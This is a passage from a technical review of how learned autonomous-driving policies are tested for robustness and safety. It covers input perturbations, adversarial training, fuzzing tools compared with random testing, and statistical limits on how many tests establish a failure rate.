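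These figures are also consistent with the good results of reinforcement learning under random errors. During training, such a policy tries random actions and often ends up in awkward positions. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that this is why it learns to recover from them. But the policy gets no such practice with false observations if the simulator always supplies correct ones.

### End-to-end and vision-language-action models

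Results for end-to-end models are harder to compare because many benchmarks report composite scores or the distance from a recorded path. *Lost in Fog* (2026) says that earlier robustness studies focused on perception and did not measure how a corrupted image affects a model's reasoning and then its trajectory.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) corrupted the sensor data and text instructions of several driving models. The models that use language were more robust to sensor corruption than the others. Among them, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA did worse on the benchmark's error measures, which the study attributes to their step-by-step reasoning, where an early misinterpretation can grow with each step. OpenEMMA still scored well on the relative collision measure, because it already collided so often on clean data that corruption could not raise the rate much. Testers should therefore report the collision rate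 on clean data alongside any relative measure, which can make a poor driving model look robust.

A model's design can limit how much faulty inputs worsen its driving. The model in *PriorEye* (2026) retrieves stored images of the places it drives through. When the researchers corrupted these images, a version that relied on them lost 19.6% of its driving score, while a version with an additional fixed memory to fall back on lost 6.8%. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports that performance declined gradually when the researchers removed detected traffic lights and signs, added false ones or changed their estimated distance.

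*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two well-known end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, in closed loop. Both drove well in steady traffic but notably worse when surrounding vehicles behaved aggressively.

A model can also be robust for the wrong reason. One that ignores its cameras and continues its previous movement will pass every test with fog or image noise. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a check in which the tester removes the images and leaves the model only its own state and history. If the driving hardly changes, passing the noise tests is no evidence that the model can handle noisy images. Most of this evidence comes from recordings and simulators. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that little work has tested such disturbances on real vehicles in closed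 loop.

### Does training against disturbances help?

Developers can include disturbances in training. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers often set this up as a game between two learning agents, one of which drives while the other tries to disturb it. IGCARL, the method proposed in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, adds two constraints for the driving agent. Its action must stay similar when the inputs change slightly, and the action it chooses on clean inputs must have a low estimated risk of collision. The first constraint requires local robustness on average, and the second discourages consistently dangerous policies.

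*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* limits how often the disturbing agent may act, since constant disturbances would dominate the training and make it unstable. The disturbing agent therefore has to learn which moments are critical. Only half of each training batch comes from disturbed steps, so the driving agent also keeps practising normal traffic.

Under large disturbances (ε = 0.05), IGCARL collided in 12.8% of drives, compared with 93.5% for SAC. Neither policy collided in undisturbed traffic, but IGCARL drove more slowly, at 12.6 m/s instead of 13.1 m/s. Under the smallest disturbance, IGCARL collided in 4.0% of drives and SAC in 0.6%, though IGCARL's results varied so much between runs that this difference could be chance. A developer who expects only small errors may gain nothing from this training.

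In the table, IGCARL's collision rate falls from 25.5% at ε = 0.03 to 12.8% at ε = 0.05. For a fixed policy, the worst-case rate cannot fall as the limit grows, because the larger limit permits every disturbance that the smaller one does. Unless the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit, the search at 0.05 missed some of the more harmful disturbances, and the true worst-case rate at that limit is higher than 12.8%.

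The evidence is more encouraging for trajectory predictors. Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive of their five predictors, on noisy data. With radio position errors of up to 2 metres, the range used in training, the retrained models' errors stayed within about 1.2 times those of the original models on clean data. At 5 metres, outside that range, they stayed within about 1.5 times. Filtering the noise out of the inputs worked much less well. At 5 metres, Forecast-MAE's final error was about 9.8 metres with a filter and 1.8 metres after retraining.

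This shows that robustness can carry over to larger disturbances of the same type, but it is much less certain whether it carries over to other types. The imitation planners in Canevaro and colleagues' comparison had been trained on disturbed positions, yet their scores still fell sharply under persistent steering and acceleration errors. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses a sensible test design for this question, replaying each simulated route with a corrupted camera, a corrupted lidar and both, and including corruption more severe than any in training. A developer who trained the lane-change policy with noisy gaps would have to test missing vehicles separately, because the policy may have learned to leave an extra two metres, which does not help if a motorcycle is missing from the object list.

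## How does randomized input testing work, and does guided search find more?

In randomized input testing, the tester draws traffic situations at random from a stated range or distribution, instead of disturbing an existing one. The tester does not have to think of dangerous cases in advance, which helps because nobody knows where a learned policy's weaknesses lie. But most random situations are harmless or impossible, so researchers have built tools that use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Published comparisons disagree on how much these tools improve on random testing.

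### Drawing thirteen numbers

For the lane-change policy, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Set a range for each input. The operational design domain gives 16.7 to 36.1 m/s (60 to 130 km/h) for the policy's own speed. Gaps could run from 0 to 200 metres and relative speeds from −30 to +30 m/s, where a positive value means that the other vehicle is faster.
2. Exclude impossible combinations. If the policy's vehicle drives at 20 m/s and another has a relative speed of −30 m/s, that vehicle is reversing along the motorway at 10 m/s.
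3. Choose a distribution, such as the uniform one, in which all values in a range are equally likely.
4. Draw thirteen numbers.
5. Run the policy on them.
6. Judge the decision with an oracle, here the rear-vehicle rule with its limit of 3 m/s².
7. Reduce each failure to its simplest form.

If the tester draws all thirteen numbers independently and uniformly, about a third of the samples contain at least one vehicle driving backwards, and step 2 removes them. It is easier to draw each vehicle's actual speed and then subtract the policy's own speed.

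For step 7, suppose the policy moves left even though a car 22 metres behind in that lane is closing at 14 m/s and would have to brake at 4.5 m/s². The sample also contains a lorry 34 metres ahead and four other vehicles. The tester removes the four one at a time, and the policy still moves left each time, so they aren't part of the cause. When the tester removes the lorry, the policy stays in its lane. The tester then varies the remaining numbers and finds that the policy makes the mistake only if the car is 15 to 25 metres behind and closing at 13 to 16 m/s while the lorry is 30 to 40 metres ahead. This description is much more useful to a developer than the original thirteen numbers.

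*DriveFuzz* (2022), which presents a tool for testing complete driving systems in simulation, describes a crash in Autoware, an open-source driving system, that depended on an obstacle's position. The researchers moved a stationary obstacle near an intersection in small steps. Autoware hit it while turning only if it stood between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the vehicle's starting position, regardless of the obstacle's colour, its shape or the weather. A position chosen uniformly at random from an 80-metre range would fall within this 66-centimetre window less than 1% of the time.

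### Single moments and whole scenarios

A test on thirteen numbers covers a single moment, so it cannot show what a wrong decision leads to. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) examined how often wrong decisions lead to a crash. They ran a learned driving policy through 1,000 ten-second drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and forced it to steer fully left or right at randomly chosen moments. A single wrong command among the hundred in each drive never caused a collision. Even when half the commands were wrong, only 11.5% of drives ended in a collision.

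These figures probably understate the danger for the lane-change policy. Each wrong command lasted a tenth of a second and the next one could correct it, but a wrong "move left" starts a manoeuvre that may take several seconds.

Testing whole scenarios requires sampling a starting situation and, in some methods, the later behaviour of the other vehicles. Pang and colleagues randomize only the start, because a car that suddenly changes position mid-drive makes the sequence impossible. *AV Fuzzer* (2020) also varies what the other vehicles do. It defines a scenario as a list of manoeuvres for each of them, such as accelerating to 50 mph and then moving to the left lane.

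Whole scenarios take much longer to test than the bare network. The defect in the example covers a twentieth of the range of each of three inputs, so uniform random sampling finds it about once in 8,000 samples. The bare network can process that many in well under a second. In *AV Fuzzer*, a simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, and at that speed 8,000 runs would take 20 days. Each further condition the defect depends on multiplies the time again. This is the main reason to look for a better method than random sampling.

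### Uniform samples and recorded traffic

Uniform sampling produces dangerous situations far more often than they occur on a real motorway. With the ranges above, roughly one sample in eight has a car on the left so close and so fast that moving left would break the rear-vehicle rule. This makes uniform sampling useful for finding mistakes, but the share of samples that fail is a poor estimate of how often the policy would fail on the road.

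The alternative is to sample from recorded traffic. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes one such tool, DoFuzz, which builds scenarios from traffic patterns and from trajectories learned from real driving data. It then prioritises scenarios with new behaviour.

Recorded data help only if the tester keeps values from the same situation together. A 5-metre gap is common in a traffic jam, and a closing speed of 20 m/s occurs on an open road, but the two hardly ever occur together. A tester who draws the gap from one recording and the speed from another can create a situation that almost no driver has met. Drawing complete situations avoids this, but then most samples are uneventful, and none can contain an event that wasn't recorded.

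### Failures that do not matter

A random scenario can start with a car 5 metres ahead of the automated vehicle, in the same lane and driving 25 m/s slower. The two collide a fifth of a second later, whatever action the policy selects. Developers who retrain the policy on such unavoidable crashes may make it worse in ordinary traffic.

Tools exclude these cases in different ways. *DriveFuzz* starts all road users at least a few metres apart and caps their speed, for example at 20 mph for vehicles and 6 mph for pedestrians. Pang and colleagues start the tested car from rest, so it could always avoid a crash by staying still. Both rules make most failures avoidable, but they would remove nearly everything worth testing in the lane-change policy, because its hardest cases involve fast cars approaching from behind while the tested car is also driving at speed.

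*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) shows that restricting where test objects may go also saves time. Its tool, PlanFuzz, looks for needless stops and abandoned manoeuvres instead of crashes. It places objects where they give the vehicle no reason to change its behaviour, such as cardboard boxes beside the lane, and reports a failure if the planner stops anyway. Without the placement rules, the tool found the same faults but took 3.6 times as long on average.

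### The loop of a fuzzer

Fuzzing is automated testing that repeatedly changes (mutates) inputs, often guided by earlier results. The fuzzer of Pang and colleagues works on any policy that acts step by step and receives a reward. Applied to the lane-change policy, its loop would be:

1. Draw a pool of random starting situations. Simulate each one twice, the second time with a small change, and record the total reward of both drives.
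2. Calculate the sensitivity of each situation, which is the difference between the two rewards divided by the size of the change.
3. Pick a situation from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. If the pool holds three situations with sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, the fuzzer picks the first 60% of the time.
4. Mutate it, for example by moving each car a little, and check that the result is still possible.
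5. Simulate the new situation. If the vehicle crashes, save the situation as a failure.
6. If it does not crash but earns less reward than its parent, or if the drive is unlike earlier ones, calculate the new situation's sensitivity and add it to the pool.
7. Return to step 3 until the time runs out.

For "unlike earlier ones" in step 6, the fuzzer estimates how densely earlier drives cover the region of the new one:

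p(s₀) · ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

Here s₀ is the starting situation, sₜ is the situation at step t, and p is a probability density that the fuzzer fits to the drives so far. A low value means few earlier drives looked like this one.

The loop uses low reward as a sign of danger, but this does not work for the lane-change policy because its reward ignores collisions. A low total reward means only that the vehicle drove below its desired speed, so the fuzzer would steer the search toward traffic jams. The tester would have to replace the reward with a measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during the drive.

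### Other ways to steer the search

Many fuzzers for ordinary software are coverage-guided, meaning they keep an input if it makes the program run code that no earlier input reached. This gives little guidance for a neural network, because the lane-change policy multiplies and adds the same 5,251 numbers whatever the traffic looks like. Code coverage also works poorly for hand-written driving systems. *DriveFuzz* found that it quickly stops rising regardless of testing progress, because the same loops run repeatedly with different data. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) is more favorable to coverage as a guide. It reports flaws in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, that random or hand-written tests could hardly have found and that the developers have since fixed.

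Evolutionary search needs a score for how dangerous a drive was. *AV Fuzzer* subtracts the distance the car needs to stop from the distance it can safely travel, and uses the lowest value during the drive. It starts with a group of random scenarios, favours the most dangerous, and forms new ones by exchanging vehicles between two scenarios or changing single manoeuvres. If the scores stop improving, it generates 1,000 random candidates and continues with those least like the scenarios it has already tried. *DriveFuzz* instead adds one road user or puddle per round, tries several variants and keeps the one that leads to the worst driving. Its score deducts points for hard braking, hard acceleration, sharp turns, skidding and coming close to others.

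A surrogate model is a fast model, trained on the results so far, that predicts which scenarios will end badly. It saves simulation time because the tester can simulate those scenarios first. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) combines a neural network with evolutionary search. *SimADFuzz* (2024) also predicts violations, and it mutates vehicles close to the tested car more often because distant ones rarely affect it.

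In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning agent decides at each step what happens around the tested vehicle and earns a reward when that vehicle fails. Many versions also reward likely events, so that the agent looks for a plausible route to the failure. Learned adversarial traffic uses the same idea but puts less emphasis on plausibility. In MORLOT, a 2023 method, the agent has 17 possible actions, which slightly change how a car in front drives, how a pedestrian moves, or the weather. It keeps a separate table of learned values for each of six requirements and targets the requirement that seems closest to being violated.

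### Guided search compared with random testing

Four studies compared guided search with random testing closely enough for their results to be compared. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) repeated and extended the work of Pang and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) did the same for MORLOT on TransFuser, a learned driving model that uses cameras and lidar.

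| Study | System tested | Budget | Guided search | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AV Fuzzer* | Apollo 3.5, motorway | 10 hours | 5 violations | 0 violations |
| *AV Fuzzer* | Apollo 3.5, city | 10 hours | 8 violations | 1 violation |
| *Too Afraid to Drive* | Hand-written planners of Apollo and Autoware | 10 runs of up to 24 hours | 9 faults, after 46 seconds on average | The same 9 faults, after 208 seconds |
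| Mazouni and Gotlieb | Policies for seven tasks, including driving | 5,000 tests per task | More failures in six tasks | As many failures in one task |
| Giamattei and colleagues | TransFuser on three routes | 4 hours, 20 repetitions | 6.15, 16.35 and 5.45 violations (MORLOT) | 6.20, 15.35 and 5.30 violations |

Pang and colleagues reported that in twelve hours their fuzzer found about 162 crashes of a policy trained by reinforcement learning and 88 of one trained by imitation. Both policies were among the best in CARLA at the time. But they compared the fuzzer only with a version of itself that lacked the check for unfamiliar drives, not with random testing.

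Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious errors in the original program. In the driving task, it stored each drive's final situation instead of the first, so later tests started where earlier ones had ended. It included the simpler version, which does not use density estimates, for only one of the four tasks, and even there it still spent time calculating them. After the repairs, the simpler version found more failures in every task except driving. The researchers then rewrote both versions from scratch, and the simpler one found more failures in driving too, by 33% for the same number of tests. They tried 20 further settings for the density estimate, and none justified the extra calculation.

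Mutating promising situations therefore helped, but rewarding unfamiliar drives did not. The task in which neither fuzzer beat random testing was a simulated Moon landing, where only about 0.5% of starting situations led to failure. The failures were clustered, so a search that stays close to promising cases should have done well, as Mazouni and Gotlieb had expected. They regard the result as a limitation of the method.

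*Too Afraid to Drive* reports that guided search found nine faults 4.5 times as fast as random sampling on average, but much of that difference comes from one fault, which took random sampling 1,278 seconds and guided search 165. Without it, the averages are 74 and 32 seconds, a factor of 2.4. For another fault, in which Apollo treats the left lane as blocked because a car is following closely near the left lane marking, guided search took 19 seconds and random sampling 21. All these tests started from situations in which the guided tool had already found the faults, and both methods used the same rules for placing objects. A generic fuzzer with neither the rules nor the guidance found none of the nine faults in 24 hours, so for these planners the rules mattered more than the guidance.

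*AV Fuzzer* makes a stronger case for guided search. Each simulation takes 3.6 minutes, so ten hours allow only about 170 attempts, and random testing rarely produces a crash in so few. The evolutionary search found 13 violations and random testing found 1. Adaptive stress testing fell between them, with three violations on the motorway and two in the city. Because an evolutionary search often finds variants of the same violation, the gap between 13 and 1 overstates the difference in what the tester learns.

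Evaluations of newer tools also report an advantage for guided search. *SafePlanner* (2026), which tests the planning part of a driving system, found ten bugs, while a version that relied on random inputs alone found four. *SimADFuzz* detected ten more distinct violations than a version with random selection and mutation, 32 more than AV-Fuzzer and 27 more than DriveFuzz. If all these counts come from the same set-up, SimADFuzz's randomized version beat both of the older guided tools, by 22 and 17 violations. That would mean that how a tool builds its scenarios can matter more than how it chooses among them.

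MORLOT did no better than chance. Giamattei and colleagues attribute this to its learning method, which keeps a table with a value for each exact situation. Each situation is described by 19 continuous numbers, so the method almost never meets the same one twice and can rarely use what it has learned. They replaced the table with a neural network that can generalise between similar situations and gave it a single goal, a collision with the car in front. On two routes, the new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random actions did. On the third, it caused fewer. Its reward encouraged it at every step to bring the two cars closer together, and on that route it had learned to do so in a way that rarely ended in a crash.

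### What counts as one failure?

The original MORLOT study reported that MORLOT clearly outperformed random testing. Giamattei and colleagues traced this result to a program setting that determined how the simulator registered collisions. For MORLOT, a signal from the collision sensor was enough. For random testing, the calculated distance between the two vehicles had to reach zero, and in most collisions it stayed slightly above that. With that setting, random testing appeared to cause 1.70, 5.50 and 1.10 violations on the three routes. With the sensor switched on for both methods, random testing's figures rose to those in the table, and MORLOT no longer had an advantage.

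Counting duplicate violations can distort a comparison just as much. *AV Fuzzer* continued its search to 200 hours in total and found 59 violations. The researchers sorted them by trajectory and cause and found only five types, all of which had appeared in the first 20 hours. In one type, Apollo planned a long curved path around two slow cars, did not update the path when one of them accelerated, and drove between two lanes until it hit the other car. In 200 hours, random testing found one of the five types and adaptive stress testing found two. Guided search still finds more than random testing here, but by 5 to 1 instead of 13 to 1.

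Testers can recognise duplicate failures fairly objectively in a hand-written planner. *Too Afraid to Drive* counts two failures as one fault if they result from the same branches in the code. A neural network has no such branches to compare. Pang and colleagues count every starting situation that leads to a crash, so two crashes may differ only in the position of a distant car. A tester of the lane-change policy could instead reduce each failure as described above, then merge those that have the same remaining vehicles and overlapping ranges.

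A count of distinct weaknesses might also favour random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted each method's failures on a two-dimensional map. In the driving task, the failures from random testing were widely spread, while those from the fuzzers clustered in areas that random testing had covered less. They warn against reading too much into the map because it compresses 406-dimensional inputs, but one would expect clusters from a method that keeps mutating its best inputs. The improved agent of Giamattei and colleagues is an extreme case. On the two routes where it won, it mostly steered the car ahead into roadside obstacles, leaving the car's tail sticking out into TransFuser's lane. TransFuser could not avoid a car standing partly in its lane, and nearly all the collisions, including those caused by random actions, show this one weakness.

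*DriveFuzz* reports 34 bugs, but not all are clearly the fault of the driving software. Three are in the simulator. In another four, Autoware and CARLA's own driving program fail to escape when another vehicle hits them from the side or from behind. It would be better if they took evasive action, but many people would blame the other driver. The remaining 27 bugs include two that matter for lane changes. CARLA's program cut in front of another car and hit it, and it checked for obstacles only in its current lane, even while moving into the next one.

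The rules for lesser violations vary too. Yang, Zhou and Chen compared the oracles of seven fuzzers in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. DriveFuzz registers speeding as soon as a car exceeds the limit, while TM-Fuzzer allows 2 km/h more. A car counts as stuck after 20, 30 or 60 seconds, depending on the tool. They list 20 seconds for DriveFuzz, although its own paper gives 60. These lesser violations can make up much of a fuzzer's total. *SimADFuzz* found only four collisions in InterFuser, an end-to-end driving model, so most of the violations it found were milder.

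Yang and colleagues then gave five fuzzers the same oracles and starting scenarios and ran them for more than 500 hours on InterFuser, Autoware and a third driving system. The choice of starting scenarios alone could change how many violations a fuzzer triggered, so a ranking from a single set is weak evidence. Code coverage did not separate good fuzzers from bad ones, but the share of the map the tests reached usefully supplemented the number of violations. *Drivora* (2026) offers a common test platform with twelve driving systems, which should make fairer comparisons easier, but it leaves a broad comparison of testing techniques to future work.

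### When plain random testing is enough

Random testing is a good way to find failures in the bare lane-change network. A million samples take seconds, and the defect that occurs once in 8,000 samples would show up about 125 times. Testers gain more from improving the ranges, constraints and oracle than from designing a clever search. For a complete vehicle in a detailed simulator, where fewer than 200 drives can be run in a night, guided search is worth using, provided that its score falls as danger rises. It makes sense to reserve some of those drives for random scenarios, because a search that keeps returning to one weakness may never reach the others.

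Random testing is also the baseline that any guided tool has to beat under the same constraints, starting scenarios, oracle and computing time. It can also estimate how often a policy fails, which guided search cannot do without further correction. In the experiments of Pang and colleagues, the policy trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 4.7% of the drives that the fuzzer chose, but only once in the preceding two hours of random sampling.

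## How many randomized tests would be enough?

If the lane-change policy passes 1,000 random tests in a row, it may still fail the next one, but it probably does not fail often. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate after such a run, and the number of tests needed to support a particular claim about that rate. Claims about fatal crashes require so many tests that researchers have looked for ways to use fewer, or for a measure of coverage that could indicate when to stop.

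### The limit after a run without failures

Suppose the policy fails each random test with probability r. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The tester rules out every r that would make such a run less than 5% likely, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The approximation works for small r because ln(1 − r) is then close to −r, and ln(0.05) is −2.996. To show with 95% confidence that the policy fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests, the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. After n tests without a failure, the tester can claim with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

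In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

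These figures are best cases because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over 400 years and with about 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists similar estimates of 5 to 30 billion miles and criticises them for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above.

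### Failures, retries and earlier evidence

A 95% confidence level limits how often a bad policy passes by luck, but it does not mean that a policy that passed has a 95% chance of being good. This matters for learned policies because developers retrain them often. If they run 2,995 fresh tests on each of twenty versions, and every version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each test, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes all its tests.

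The tester can also plan to tolerate failures. With one failure the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to 6.3/n. But the tester must choose the number allowed before testing starts. Suppose the tester plans 3,000 tests but, if the policy fails once, extends the series to 4,750 and accepts the policy if it doesn't fail again. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

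Sequential tests avoid this problem by setting rules in advance for when to stop or continue. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* finds that these tests save effort mainly when failures occur, because the tester does not have to start again. They hardly reduce the minimum distance for a system that never fails.

A lower confidence level reduces the number of tests more directly. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which cuts 3/r to 0.7/r. An example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, and the standard sets no minimum. Going from 67% to 99% roughly quadruples the distance. (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives a factor of 4.6, which would fit a starting point of 63%.)

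Testers already know something about a vehicle before it goes on the road, so ignoring that evidence seems wasteful. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that testers should ask how much the driving adds to the claims they could already make. Bayesian statistics can do this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the tester's beliefs before the tests. Choosing the prior is difficult. One that treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives the same 3/n, while Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that favours low rates, gives 1.9/n. Switching to Jeffreys' prior saves about a thousand of the 2,995 tests, although the tester has learned nothing new about the policy.

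### When the limit applies

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they are drawn from real operating conditions, and that the system does not change. All three assumptions are problematic for the lane-change policy.

If the network makes ten decisions a second, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means a bad decision every 100 seconds on average. To show that bad decisions occur less than once in 1,000 hours, the tester needs 108 million tests without a failure. The network alone can process that many inputs in minutes, but the situations must be independent, and ten consecutive snapshots of the same traffic are hardly more informative than one. If the surrounding traffic changes completely about once a minute, collecting 108 million independent situations takes about 205 years of driving.

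A tester will therefore generate most of the situations with a traffic model, so the limit applies to the traffic that model produces. Although uniform sampling produces many dangerous gaps, the limit is not necessarily a cautious estimate for the road, because real traffic may contain more of the situations in which the policy fails.

The count of tests starts again after retraining. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles, but with more than one version of its software. The limit also covers only failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle accepts cut-ins 5 metres ahead of another car, a million passed tests are no evidence that the vehicle avoids them.

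### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by making dangerous situations more frequent and then correcting for this. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on the road, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) equal to 1 if the policy fails in x and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate on the road is

r̂ = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each test has weight p/q, so a failure in a situation the tester has made 5,000 times more frequent counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

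Suppose a fast car is close behind on the left in 1 of 10,000 road situations, and the policy pulls out in front of it one time in ten. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. The tester includes the fast car in half of all tests, so each of those tests has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 tests, about 500 contain the fast car and about 50 of those end in failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Plain random testing would need 5 million tests to produce about 50 failures.

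Now suppose the policy also fails in 40% of situations where a motorcycle is riding between the lanes, and that these make up 1 in 20,000 of all situations. This adds 2 failures per 100,000 situations, so the true failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If the tester did not think of these motorcycles and the test never produces them, the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000, however the test results are weighted.

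The result is hardly better if motorcycles appear in one test in a million. Each such test has a weight of 50, but a series of 1,000 tests has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of containing a motorcycle failure. When it does, the estimate jumps to 5%, which is far too high. The average over very many series is correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But almost every series understates the risk by two thirds, and its results give no sign of the error.

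Drawing a tenth of the tests from ordinary traffic is a sensible precaution, because it keeps every weight below 10 and prevents the large jumps. It does not solve the problem of finding the motorcycle failures, because only about one series in 500 will have one among those 100 tests.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes choosing q as the main challenge, especially when a situation has many parameters. It reports finding no study that used importance sampling to shorten road tests. It also advises against selecting routes only because failures happened there, since the failures may be unrelated to the route.

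### Accelerated testing with learned traffic

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier work that applied importance sampling to lane changes. The best-known attempt to extend the method to longer drives with many vehicles is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). In its simulator, the surrounding vehicles mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them perform a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability, and the importance-sampling weights later correct the results for this.

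Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train such a network, because nearly all driving is uneventful and gives it nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one comparison, this "dense" reinforcement learning discarded 99.3% of all time steps and trained the network to cause crashes.

Plain simulation needed 190 million tests, each covering 400 metres of driving on a simulated two-lane motorway, to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments. They also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks.

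Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent per test on the simulated motorway, but the saving in testing was only about a tenth of what that increase might suggest. This is probably because the crashes had very different weights. A few heavily weighted crashes can dominate an estimate, and it takes many tests to average them out.

The study also tested a variant in which the network learned only from tests it had selected itself. The crash rate rose steadily during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test environment underestimated the vehicle's true crash rate. Feng and colleagues could detect this because they had run 234 million plain simulations for comparison. A developer who needs the method because they can't run that many simulations would not notice the error.

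In this work, "unbiased" means that the result agrees on average with plain simulation in the same traffic model. Feng and colleagues argue that their model represents the real world because they built it entirely from recorded driving, but the recordings may lack the rare behaviour that matters most. The same learned traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining, with a speed-up of about 1,000 times. This is encouraging, but two driving models are too few to show that the traffic would expose the particular weaknesses of any learned policy.

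Later work has moved towards adapting the tests and finding more varied failures. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites a 2025 follow-up by Feng on adaptive test environments, and *DiCriTest* (2025) looks for scenarios that are diverse as well as critical. But in 2026, Shinde and colleagues described a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that computers can run.

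### Counting bad decisions instead of crashes

Testers can also count something more frequent than crashes. An annex of ISO 21448 breaks down the accepted rate of harm, A, into

A = R · P(E) · P(C) · P(S)

R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, that nobody then prevents the accident, and that the accident is severe enough to count.

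Showing that the policy meets the earlier benchmark of 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles takes 70 million miles without a crash. If one bad lane change in 50 leads to a crash because the driver behind fails to brake in time, the policy can make 2,150 bad lane changes per billion miles and still meet the benchmark. In that case, 1.4 million miles without a bad lane change are enough.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* objects that several kinds of behaviour can lead to the same harm. In its example, ice slides off a lorry's roof. It can hit the automated vehicle because that vehicle follows too closely or because it swerves badly. The developer has to add up the risk from every such chain of events:

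P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(harm | E, B, T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B the hazardous behaviour and E the hazardous event. The example in ISO 21448 includes only one chain and does not mention this simplification. The lane-change policy's 43 crashes would have to be divided among bad gaps, collisions with cars from two lanes away and aborted manoeuvres. Even the full sum includes only chains that somebody has identified.

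Another objection is that the probabilities depend on the system. The figure of one crash per 50 bad lane changes might come from human drivers, who misjudge gaps by a few metres. A policy that makes fewer bad lane changes, but picks much shorter gaps in those it does make, would cause more crashes per mistake, and the 1.4 million miles would no longer be enough.

ISO also allows developers to measure the trigger and the response separately. For example, road recordings may show with 97.5% confidence that a fast car approaches on the left at most once per 100 kilometres. If the policy then passes about 3,700 simulations of this situation, the developer can claim, also with 97.5% confidence, that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such situations. Together, the two results support a rate below one bad lane change per 100,000 kilometres with at least 95% confidence. Road testing alone would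 take 300,000 kilometres. The combined claim holds only if the simulated fast cars resemble the recorded ones and the policy makes no bad lane changes for other reasons.

### Ten trillion situations for a single moment

Testers can also decide when to stop by measuring coverage instead of estimating a failure rate. Coverage is how much of the space of possible situations the tests have reached. If each of the thirteen inputs takes only ten values, there are 10¹³ combinations for a single moment. Running them all on the bare network at a million tests a second would take almost four months.

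Scenarios are much harder to cover. Feng and colleagues let each of eight surrounding vehicles take any of 33 actions every tenth of a second, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations at each step.

Even running all 10¹³ tests could miss a simple defect. In the earlier example, the policy pulls out wrongly if a car is 15 to 25 metres behind on the left, closing at 13 to 16 m/s, while a lorry is 30 to 40 metres ahead. With ten evenly spaced values over a range of 200 metres, the grid covers distances of 10, 30, 50 metres and so on. None lies between 15 and 25 metres, so the grid never triggers a defect that random sampling finds about once in 8,000 tests. Grid testing is reliable only if nothing unexpected happens between the grid points. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reports that this condition does not hold in general and that one survey found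 no method to ensure it.
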